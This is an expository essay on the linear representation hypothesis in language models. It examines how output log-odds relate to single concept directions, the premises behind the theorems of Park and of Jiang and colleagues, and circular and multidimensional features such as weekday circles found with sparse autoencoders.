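# Circular, multidimensional and magnitude-coded features: where output log-odds fail to predict single linear directions

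## Log-odds and linear directions at the output of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Inside the network, the text exists only as lists of numbers, and many researchers study how those numbers represent concepts such as the gender of a noun or the language of a sentence. The most popular answer is the linear representation hypothesis. It treats each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to the hypothesis, a concept has a single direction in that space, and the point's position along that direction gives the concept's value. The idea grew out of word vectors of the early 2010s, in which the step from "king" to "queen" ran nearly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* (Veitch, 2023) called the hypothesis "widely believed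 folk wisdom".

A language model's last step converts a vector into probabilities. Because of the form of that conversion, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities (their log-odds) is a linear function of the vector. With some assumptions about a concept, this implies that the concept has a single direction at the output. This log-odds argument is one explanation for why networks would represent concepts as single directions, and people often extend it to the rest of the network.

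Researchers have since found representations that are not single directions. Some models arrange weekdays and months in circles, some features span several dimensions and cannot be split into simpler ones, and some recurrent networks encode a token's position in the magnitude of a vector. Whether these findings contradict the log-odds argument or fall outside it depends on what the argument assumes, and the part that has been proved is much narrower than the popular version.

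### From text to probabilities

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-2, a Meta model on which much of this research relies, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each input token in a table, then revises these vectors through a series of layers. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, describes Gaperon, a model based on the LLaMA design with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

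Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing hidden state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a residual stream, a running total that passes through the whole network. The functions that compute these outputs are not linear, so a hidden state late in the network is not a linear function of an earlier one.

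After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state at the final position, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size. It then takes the dot product of the result with each vocabulary token's unembedding vector, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum is the token's score, or logit. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same sequence as normalisation, then the unembedding matrix, then a function called the softmax.

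The softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes everything positive, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Write x for the text so far, f(x) for the normalised last hidden state and g(y) for the unembedding of token y. The probability of y is then

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

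### The log-odds identity

Now take two tokens, a and b, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. Both have the same denominator, so it cancels, and what remains is exp(f(x)·g(a)) / exp(f(x)·g(b)). Taking the logarithm gives

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x)·g(a) − f(x)·g(b) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

For example, suppose hidden states have two entries, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the text "The ruler of the kingdom is the" produces the last hidden state f(x) = (2, 1).

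| Token | Unembedding | Score | e to the score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 33.1 | 0.721 |
| queen | (1.5, −0.5) | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.265 |
| cabbage | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.013 |

"King" is about 2.72 times as probable as "queen", and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1. The identity gives the same number faster, since the difference g(king) − g(queen) is (0, 1) and its dot product with (2, 1) is 1. The first entry of the hidden state doesn't affect these log-odds. If it rises from 2 to 5, the probability of "cabbage" falls almost to zero and that of "king" rises slightly to 0.731, but the log-odds between "king" and "queen" stay at 1. If the second entry drops from 1 to −1, the log-odds become −1 and "queen" is more probable than "king".

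Some models add a constant (a bias) to each token's score, as Ferrando and colleagues mention, so their log-odds also include a constant. The relation holds for the normalised vector but not for the hidden state before normalisation, because normalising divides the state by a quantity computed from the state itself.

The identity holds for any pair of tokens, even "king" and "cabbage", and would hold in a network with random weights, so it does not depend on concepts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens contains about 512 million pairs, each with its own difference vector. Gender has a single direction at the output only if the pairs that differ in gender have parallel difference vectors. The identity does not imply this, so the log-odds argument has to establish it separately. Suppose g(king) − g(queen) is (0, 1) and g(man) − g(woman) is (0, 2). Then both contrasts depend only on the second entry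 of the hidden state, and the log-odds of "man" over "woman" are always twice those of "king" over "queen". If g(man) − g(woman) were (1, 1) instead, the two contrasts would depend on different directions, and no single direction would represent gender.

### Concepts as contrasts between tokens

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) precisely define a concept's direction. They define a concept as something that one can change in isolation, and they specify it by pairs of output words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". For simplicity, they consider only concepts with two values, and they assume that the output word reveals the concept's value. A concept has an unembedding representation if the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors points the same way for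 every pair, though its length may vary.

Given such a direction, the identity implies that the log-odds within any pair equal the dot product of the last hidden state with the direction, times a positive factor that depends on the pair. Park and colleagues use this to connect three things that people had meant by "linear". The first is that differences between words are parallel. The second is that a linear probe, a small model trained to read a concept from hidden states, can measure the concept. The third is that adding a suitable vector to the hidden state changes the concept without changing other concepts.

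Their tests on LLaMA-2 covered 27 concepts, among them verb forms, plurals, gender and translation between pairs of languages. For all but one, the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's average direction much better than differences between random words did. They also ran an intervention, an experiment that changes part of a hidden state and observes the output. They added increasing amounts of a male-to-female vector to the hidden state for the context "Long live the". "Queen" became the most probable next word, and "king" dropped out of the top five.

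They transformed the average difference of unembeddings before adding it, because the identity does not determine the angles between difference vectors. In the small example, halving the second entry of every hidden state and doubling the second entry of every unembedding leaves every dot product, and so every probability, unchanged. But two difference vectors at right angles, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (1, 2) and (1, −2), which are not at right angles. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, which are the same for both sets of angles. Parallel vectors stay parallel under any such change.

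Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a vector for reading a concept and a vector for shifting it are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of the same length. In the log-odds identity, g(a) − g(b) is a reading vector, which turns a hidden state into a number. The identity does not determine whether adding that vector to a hidden state has a sensible effect.

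Park and colleagues take parallel differences as their definition and test whether real models satisfy it, rather than deriving parallel differences from how a model learns.

### A model with binary concepts

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to supply that derivation. They model language as a simplified process in which hidden binary concepts, C₁ to Cₘ, each with the value 0 or 1, connect the context to the next token. In their running example, one concept is whether the next word refers to royalty and another is the word's gender.

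A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty at "yes" and leaves gender open. Jiang and colleagues call the fixed ones the context's core concepts, and in their model two contexts with the same core concepts get the same predictions. One can therefore write a context as a string with one symbol per concept, which is 0 or 1 if the concept is fixed and a diamond if it is open.

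A token, by contrast, specifies the value of every concept. Jiang and colleagues assume for simplicity that each combination of values has its own token, so "queen" specifies both "royal" and "female". This guarantees that for each concept, there are pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept. Predicting the next token then means predicting the open concepts from the fixed ones, so the probability of "queen" after the ruler sentence is the probability of "female" given "royal".

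The concepts may depend on one another. Jiang and colleagues describe this dependence with a Markov random field, a network in which linked concepts are neighbours. Given the values of a concept's neighbours, the remaining concepts add no information about that concept.

The learning side has functions f and g joined by a softmax, as in a real language model. But f and g are lookup tables that give each type of context and each token its own freely adjustable vector. They have no counterpart to attention or layers.

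### Why constant log-odds give parallel differences

Theorem 3 of Jiang and colleagues applies to one concept at a time, such as gender. It assumes that the trained model gives the same log-odds in every context that leaves gender open and for every pair of tokens that differ only in gender, and that this value equals the overall log-odds of gender, log [p(Cᵢ = 0) / p(Cᵢ = 1)]. Under these assumptions, the difference vectors of all those pairs are parallel after projection onto the space spanned by the hidden states of those contexts.

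By the identity, the assumption means that the difference vectors "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have the same dot product with each of those hidden states. A vector's dot products with a set of vectors determine its projection onto the space they span, so the two difference vectors have the same projection onto the span of those hidden states.

Suppose male tokens are three times as probable as female ones in every context that leaves gender open, so the log-odds are log 3, or about 1.1. Suppose also that the hidden state is (1, 1, 0) when such a context fixes "royal" and (1, −1, 0) when it fixes "not royal". If the difference vector is (u, v, w), the assumption requires u + v = 1.1 and u − v = 1.1, so u = 1.1 and v = 0 for both pairs. The third entry, w, is unconstrained because both hidden states are zero there. It could be 5 for "king" and "queen" and −2 for "man" and "woman",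 so the theorem needs the projection.

Contexts that settle gender, such as one ending in "she is the", cannot determine w. In those contexts one token of each pair has a true probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is not finite, so no finite dot product can match it. Jiang and colleagues handle this part of the space later, with a different method.

The result is slightly odd because the projected vectors are identical, not merely parallel, in exactly the contexts where the log-odds of gender never vary. If male and female tokens were equally probable, the log-odds and the projections would all be 0, so the projections would be parallel only trivially. The theorem doesn't cover contexts in which a model has learned that the next word is male, or that it is female.

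According to Jiang and colleagues, log-odds are constant when concepts are independent of each other in the training data. If knowing that someone is royal doesn't help predict their gender, the odds of "male" given "royal" equal the odds of "male" overall, and the same holds for every other combination of fixed concepts. But the theorem's condition also covers token pairs that the context rules out. In the stylised process, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" excludes both "man" and "woman", so both have a true probability of zero and their ratio is undefined. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the trained model will have some ratio between these two tiny probabilities. The theorem requires that ratio to be 3 to 1 like the rest, which independence in the data does not guarantee.

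For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result in an appendix. If a concept's log-odds depend on the values of its k neighbours, the projected difference vectors lie in a subspace with at most 2ᵏ dimensions. The projection is onto contexts that fix all the neighbours and leave the concept itself open. With no neighbours, the subspace has one dimension, so the vectors are parallel, as before. With three neighbours, it can have up to eight dimensions. Jiang and colleagues connect this result with other researchers' earlier finding that truthfulness seemed to occupy more than one dimension.

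The bound is loose. If royal contexts favour the male token 3 to 1 and other contexts are even, the equations in the example become u + v = 1.1 and u − v = 0, which gives u = v = 0.55. The appendix's assumption, too, covers pairs that the context excludes, so this solution again applies to both pairs and the projections still coincide. More dimensions are possible if the trained model matches the correct odds only for the pairs that a context allows, because the equation for royal contexts then constrains only "king" and "queen", and the one for other contexts constrains only "man" and "woman".

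### Parallel differences from gradient descent

Jiang and colleagues regard matching log-odds in every context as a strict requirement for real language. They also noticed that linear directions appeared in simulations where concepts depended on each other at random, which Theorem 3 does not explain. In Theorem 4, they address the problem by considering the training procedure.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. If a context establishes only that the gender is male, "queen" should have probability zero relative to "king". A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the log-odds of "king" over "queen" up. After a context that establishes only that the gender is female, training keeps pushing them down.

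If the male context is (1, 1) and the female context is (−1, 1), each training step adds positive multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1) to the difference vector of "king" and "queen". The first entry grows without limit and the second shrinks towards zero, so the vector turns towards (1, 0) wherever it started. The difference vector of "man" and "woman" also turns towards (1, 0), because the same two contexts act on it. For the general case, Jiang and colleagues use a known result about classifiers: gradient descent on a problem of this kind converges in direction to the separator with the widest margin between the two cases. That separator depends only on the two context vectors. It follows that the cosine of the angle between any two of the concept's difference vectors tends to 1 (Theorem 4), so they become parallel. This result doesn't require a projection or constant log-odds for the concept.

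This result is proved for a heavily simplified training problem with one concept and only the two contexts just described. The error measure is an exponential function of the dot products, instead of the cross-entropy that real training minimises. Only the unembeddings change during training, while the context vectors stay fixed. The vectors become exactly parallel only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Theorem 5 covers the case where the context vectors and unembeddings are trained together. It assumes that all the vectors start out at right angles to each other, with equal lengths among the context vectors and among the difference vectors. The difference between the two context vectors then lines up with the unembedding differences too.

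In less restricted simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated random dependence structures among three to seven binary concepts and trained the lookup tables with cross-entropy. The average cosine similarity among the unembedding differences for a concept was between 0.972 and 0.997, where 1 means parallel. In LLaMA-2, differences for the same concept also aligned better with each other than with those for other concepts, but the directions of contexts and tokens matched less closely than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that one reason is that abstract concepts may not lie in a one-dimensional space.

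How close ordinary training comes to the limit is an empirical question. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, trained an image network on pictures of simple shapes and tracked the alignment of a concept's difference vectors. The alignment did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. They also solved a small linear network exactly and found that the final alignment depends on the structure of the inputs and targets, and is perfect only if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction between the concepts. Their network minimises squared error and has no softmax, so these results do not conflict with Theorem 4. They do suggest that a theorem about the limit is a poor predictor of how parallel the vectors will be in a given trained model.

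### The extended argument, step by step

The extended log-odds argument adds to the log-odds argument the claim that the same linear structure holds inside the network. Most informal versions amount to the following, although nobody seems to have written it down in quite this form.

1. The model turns its last hidden state into probabilities through a softmax, so the log-odds between tokens a and b are f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).
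2. The concept has two values. This is the **binary premise**.
3. The concept's value shows as a contrast between possible next tokens, so that there are pairs of tokens which differ in the concept and in nothing else. This is the **token premise**.
4. The concept's log-odds do not depend on the other concepts. This is the **constancy premise**.
5. Therefore the difference vectors of all the concept's token pairs are parallel, and the last hidden state represents the concept along a single direction.
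6. Intermediate layers, meaning all the layers before the one whose hidden state is turned directly into token scores, share the geometry of the output layer. This is the **inheritance premise**.
7. Therefore the network represents the concept along a single direction in its intermediate layers too.

Step 1 is algebra and holds for every model with this kind of output. Jiang and colleagues build the binary and token premises into their model, where concepts are binary by definition and every token reveals all of them. Park and colleagues make the same two assumptions. The token premise excludes some familiar concepts, such as truthfulness, which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives as an example of a concept that does not correspond to particular pairs of tokens.

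Theorem 3 proves that steps 1 to 4 imply parallel difference vectors in the projected space, for a trained model whose log-odds are constant even for pairs that the context excludes. Theorem 4 also proves that the vectors are parallel, but only for the simplified training problem. It does not assume constant log-odds, though it still requires the binary and token premises.

None of these theorems proves step 6, the inheritance premise, which step 7 depends on. The premise is an addition to the log-odds argument. The lookup tables of Jiang and colleagues have no intermediate layers, so their proofs cannot cover such layers. Park and colleagues write that they do not address intermediate-layer activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make the same point about both sets of proofs in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

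The softmax identity applies only to the last hidden state, so extending it to earlier layers requires a further premise. That premise is appealing because the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so one can apply the final normalisation and the unembeddings to an intermediate hidden state and read off token scores as if the network had ended there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses this technique, the logit lens, to measure at which layers the correct next token is already linearly accessible. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) instead argues for linear structure inside the network from the linear maps through which the parts of a transformer pass information to each other, an argument that needs its own premises.

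## What makes a feature linear, multidimensional or irreducible

According to the log-odds argument, a concept has a single direction. People who call a representation linear sometimes mean this, but they may also mean that features combine by addition and scale with intensity, or that a feature can be read with a linear function. Representing weekdays as a circle contradicts the single-direction claim but is compatible with addition and scaling.

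### Directions, addition and scaling

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small networks by Anthropic researchers, called a representation linear if each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and strengths x₁ and x₂, the hidden state contains x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

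Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind that definition, called it confusing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) because it combines two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. His criteria for the second are "composition as addition", meaning that the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors, and "intensity as scaling", meaning that a stronger instance of a feature has a longer vector pointing the same way. Olah considers linearity in this sense "much deeper" than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability work could continue with little change if some features had several dimensions, but if addition and scaling failed, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights.

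To see the difference, place the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1.

| Day | Angle | First coordinate (cosine) | Second coordinate (sine) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

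The points don't lie on a line, and no single coordinate preserves the cycle. Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. So the feature is not one-dimensional, but it can still meet both of Olah's criteria. The network can add the weekday's vector to the vectors for everything else in the text. It can also double both coordinates when the text is more strongly about a weekday, which moves the point outward but doesn't change its angle, and the angle alone determines the day. Onion representations, in which a vector's magnitude marks a token's position in a sequence, break the scaling criterion because changing the magnitude changes which position the vector marks.

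Olah was responding to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which reported the discovery of such circles. Engels and colleagues later added "One-Dimensionally" to the title after a discussion among interpretability researchers, along with a footnote agreeing that their features are linear in the sense that each lies within a low-dimensional linear subspace. They call the features non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. They also split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every representation lies along a line and that hidden states are sparse sums of such representations, and they dispute only the first.

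The footnote's sense of "linear" is weaker than Olah's. For example, a feature could form a spiral in a plane, where each step outward represents something different. That feature would lie in a two-dimensional subspace but violate Olah's condition that scaling represents intensity.

### Reading a feature with a linear function

Olah mentions a possible third criterion, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but is unsure how to formalise it or whether it belongs in the definition. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that features can combine by addition without meeting this criterion. They say a network represents features linearly if the hidden state is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. They call the features linearly accessible if each has a probe vector whose dot product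 with the hidden state is within a small error of the feature's value.

Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. A non-linear decoder can recover them all from a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k). For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that the number must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and that k²·log m suffices. Linear probes need more dimensions because of interference: each probe picks up a little of every other active feature, and these k small errors add up when they have the same sign. A network could therefore store features as sums in a space with too few dimensions for linear probes to recover them.

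Even when no other feature is active, no linear function of the weekday circle's two coordinates can closely match a value that is 1 on Monday and 0 on every other day. The best one is off by 0.40 on some days, only slightly better than the 0.50 error from always answering 0.5. A linear probe with a threshold can still classify the days perfectly, because a straight line can separate any corner of a heptagon from the others.

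*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features that a linear function can read with small error on every input from features that are merely separable by a threshold. One layer can compute the "and" or the "or" of two readable features in a form that is again readable, but features that are merely separable don't compose in this way.

A linear function can recover the cosine and sine of the day's angle, and weighted sums of the two. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) states the general rule that the shape a concept's values form in the hidden states determines which functions of the concept are linearly readable. More dimensions make more functions readable. If each day had its own direction, at right angles to the rest, a linear function could compute whether the day is Monday without error.

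Neighbouring points on a curve are nearly parallel as vectors. Olah suspects that a network may bend the curve through extra dimensions to keep them apart. If so, what looks like noise around a clean circle may be part of the representation.

Modell's experiments on LLaMA-2 fit this suggestion. Modell collected hidden states for the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, then fitted a probe to identify the functions of the year that a linear map can best predict from the hidden states. A standard probe would predict the year itself. At layer 16, the result was a curve winding through several dimensions, on which linear functions approximately separate the decades. Steering hidden states along the curve changed the years in the model's completions.

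### Some features or all of them

The hypothesis is also ambiguous about how many features it covers. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which some or many of the features a network uses are "atoms" (single directions with a specific function), from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one "much more speculative". Finding many single-direction features is not strong evidence that nearly all features are of this kind.

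Smith distinguishes both versions from the assumption that each atom has a meaning people can understand in isolation. Even if a network computed only with single directions, some of them might represent things that aren't in the text, such as an internal loop counter.

The circles are evidence against the strong feature hypothesis but not the weak one. In a discussion below the post, Smith cited Engels and colleagues as evidence that the one-dimensional model is incomplete, and noted that people could keep the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title.

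The log-odds argument supports at most the weak version, because it covers only concepts that satisfy its premises. The extended argument would support the strong version only if nearly every feature in the network satisfied the binary, token, constancy and inheritance premises.

### When a multidimensional feature is more than a pair of directions

Two coordinates describe a circle, so one could still defend single directions by saying that the network has a cosine feature and a sine feature, each with its own direction. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a criterion for when such a split is artificial.

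They define a feature as a function f that assigns a vector of d numbers to each input in some set, and they call the feature active on that set. How often the inputs occur in text then gives a probability distribution over the vectors. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates fall into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The feature is **separable**: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b).
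- The feature is a **mixture**: the distribution consists of two parts that do not overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. In symbols, p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), where w lies between 0 and 1 and δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it either separable or a mixture. The separability condition excludes properties that often occur together but don't describe the same thing, and the mixture condition excludes collections of simpler features that are active at different times.

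Real hidden states rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two graded scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all possible splits:

S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b)·log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))].

Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. It is zero for independent quantities, so a low index means that the feature is close to separable. The ε-mixture index is

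M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²]),

where the maximum runs over all directions v and offsets c. In two dimensions, each choice of v and c defines a line. The index is the largest share of the points that fits in a thin band around such a line, with a half-width of ε times the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. A high value suggests a mixture. An irreducible feature should score high on separability and low on the mixture index.

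For two-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues compute S by trying 1,000 angles and, at each one, sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid. They search for the best band by gradient descent, with ε set to 0.1.

### Clouds, codes and a heptagon

A Gaussian cloud, the bell curve in two dimensions, is reducible. Even if the cloud is a tilted oval, rotating the axes to align with it makes the coordinates independent, so S is 0. Its mixture index is only 0.08, the probability that a normally distributed number falls within a tenth of a standard deviation of its mean. A feature can therefore have a low mixture index and still be reducible.

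Engels and colleagues use latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature from language, but the example works only as an idealisation. A place in the mainland United States at 27 degrees north is in either Florida or Texas, so its latitude gives a good deal of information about its longitude. Whether the two are independent also depends on which places people write about. Modell found that many more than two functions of location were linearly readable for American place names in LLaMA-2, including some that single out individual states, so a flat map does not fully describe how the model represents these places.

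A **one-hot code** has one coordinate per value. The current value's coordinate is 1 and all others are 0. Engels and colleagues give dog breeds as an example. With seven equally common breeds, the poodle coordinate is zero for six of them, so the mixture index is 6/7, or about 0.86. The code is a mixture of simpler features that are never active together.

Arranged as a perfect heptagon, the same seven values have a very different mixture index of 2/7, or about 0.29. A line passes through at most two of the seven corners, and the band around it is too narrow to include a third, since any three corners need a band at least 0.38 wide and this one is only about 0.22 wide. Read literally, the exact definition would still make the heptagon a mixture with w = 2/7, which is one reason to prefer the graded score. A continuous circle would have an index of about 0.22.

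For the separability index, look again at the table of weekday coordinates. The second coordinate takes seven different values, so it identifies the day and therefore also fixes the first coordinate. The mutual information is then simply the entropy of the first coordinate, which takes one value with probability 1/7 and three others with probability 2/7 each:

(1/7)·log₂ 7 + 3·(2/7)·log₂(7/2) ≈ 0.40 + 1.55 = 1.95 bits.

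At most other angles, both coordinates take seven different values, and the mutual information is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. It could fall below 1.95 bits only if each coordinate had the same value for at least two days. That would require two perpendicular lines, each through a pair of corners, and a regular heptagon has none. The minimum is therefore 1.95 bits, so the feature is far from separable.

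This high score has little to do with the circle. If seven equally likely points are scattered over the plane at random, with no special alignments, the best angle makes only one pair coincide, and the mutual information is still 2.52 bits. The irregular scatter is less separable than the heptagon, but its mixture index is the same as long as no three points are nearly in line. When a feature has only a few distinct values, one coordinate usually identifies the value and therefore predicts the other coordinate. The exception is a grid, such as six points in two rows of three, where knowing the row doesn't help predict the column. Seven is prime, so seven equally likely points can't form a grid with several rows and columns.

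Real hidden states scatter around each day, which lowers these figures, but a grid of 1,600 cells can also overestimate mutual information when a cluster contains few points. Either way, a high separability index for weekdays is weak evidence of a circle, and evidence for the circular order has to come from how the points are arranged.

### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidate features without deciding in advance what to look for. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, here a hidden state x of a language model, from an intermediate code. It computes the code z = ReLU(E·x), where E is a learned matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then reconstructs x as D·z, which is a sum of the columns of D weighted by the entries of z. These columns are called dictionary elements.

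The dictionary has many more elements than the hidden state has dimensions, and training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many elements. As a result, only a few elements are active for any given token, and people can often guess an element's meaning from the texts that activate it. The design reflects the superposition hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions and using few at a time. Engels and colleagues propose a version of this hypothesis in which features can be irreducible and have several dimensions. Hidden states are still sums of features in this version, so it keeps Olah's composition as addition.

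A single element can't represent a circle. Two elements could span its plane, but both would then have to be active for nearly every point, which the penalty discourages. With more elements, an autoencoder can lower the penalty by spreading them around the circle and using only those near the current point. An autoencoder with ten elements did this in a test on an artificial circle. Elements that share a circle should therefore point in similar directions, so clustering the elements by direction should group them.

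The search has three steps:

1. Cluster the dictionary elements by the angles between them.
2. Reconstruct the hidden states using only one cluster's elements, and ignore tokens that activate none of them.
3. Find the directions along which the reconstructions vary most (their principal components), then plot the points or compute the two indices.

On artificial data with two circles in separate planes, this method recovered both circles almost exactly. Engels and colleagues then applied it to layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They grouped about 25,000 elements from an existing autoencoder into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 clusters by eye. Three of those contained circles representing the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order.

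They also ranked all 1,000 clusters by S·(1 − M), where S is the separability index and M is the mixture index, each averaged over several planes. The day, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most clusters had a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4, so these three stand out. But another way of combining the indices ranked the month cluster 105th, and the clusters ranked above the day cluster have no comparably clear interpretation.

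The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component was an intensity direction that also set the circle's radius, so the whole shape resembled a cone. This roughly matches Olah's scaling criterion, which predicts rays that spread out from a point as the feature gets stronger.

In Mistral 7B, a larger model, the search found the day and month features again. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 clusters and found no other obviously interesting, clearly irreducible feature. They don't know why they found so few. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most irreducible features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many such features.

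They also acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. It describes how hidden states are distributed, without testing whether the network uses a feature as a unit. They considered a definition based on interventions, but it requires a particular set of prompts, which doesn't suit an open-ended search. In separate experiments, they altered the circles during calendar arithmetic to test whether the network uses them, but only for days and months.

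### Why clustering may miss other shapes

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a reason to doubt the clustering. They use "manifold" loosely to mean a curved structure of few dimensions, such as a circle of days or a curve of temperatures. Ideally, an autoencoder would capture a manifold with a small, fixed group of elements that spans all of it, but it could also split the manifold into pieces, with separate elements for each. In five types of autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B, they found an intermediate state they call dilution, in which many redundant elements cover overlapping regions. On the weekday manifold, individual elements responded selectively to particular days.

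Elements that cover different parts of a manifold need not point in similar directions. Seven elements at the corners of a flat heptagon, one for each day, would still form one cluster, since neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and the clustering for Mistral kept links above 0.5. If the day elements spread into more dimensions, the similarity between neighbours could fall below 0.5 and the cluster would break up.

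Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping elements, using three elements each for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping by similarity of direction failed to recover the three groups. The best results came from measuring how often elements are active together and from an Ising model, a tool from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of elements promotes or suppresses joint activity, after removing the influence of the others. The test was small, with nine elements, and similarity of direction did find the weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral. But since this method can miss groups, the shortage of other examples is weaker evidence about how many multidimensional features exist. On a full autoencoder, the Ising method recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and also found a previously unknown structure for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla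 and colleagues still consider this kind of after-the-fact grouping unreliable.

Bhalla and colleagues describe manifolds as outside the scope of the linear representation hypothesis, while Modell calls them compatible with it. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because Bhalla and colleagues take the hypothesis to require a single direction per concept and Modell does not. Both model the hidden state as a sum of contributions from different concepts.

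*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defends a view closer to Smith's atoms. It predicts that as autoencoders grow, they keep a growing set of features that appear in every larger autoencoder. In 2024, Smith knew of no evidence for convergence on a true set of features, even in toy models. A continuous circle should be a hard case for the prediction, because no positions on it are special, so nothing would make a larger dictionary keep the positions a smaller one used. Seven well-separated days are an easier case, since a dictionary of any size could keep one element per day, whether or not the days form a circle.

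## What log-odds require of a concept with seven values

The day of the week has seven values, so the binary premise fails. Suppose the rest of the log-odds argument still applies, so that each day is a single token and the text makes clear that a day comes next. The seven tokens form 21 pairs, each with its own log-odds, but most of these are redundant. For example, the log-odds of Wednesday over Tuesday equal those of Wednesday over Monday minus those of Tuesday over Monday. The six log-odds of the other days over Monday determine the relative probabilities of all seven days.

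By the log-odds identity, each contrast is the dot product of the last hidden state with a difference vector such as g(Tuesday) − g(Monday). Six such vectors can span up to six dimensions, so the identity yields a subspace instead of a single direction. The odds among the days depend only on the part of the hidden state inside that subspace. The subspace could have fewer than six dimensions, since the difference vectors could also lie in a plane or along one line.

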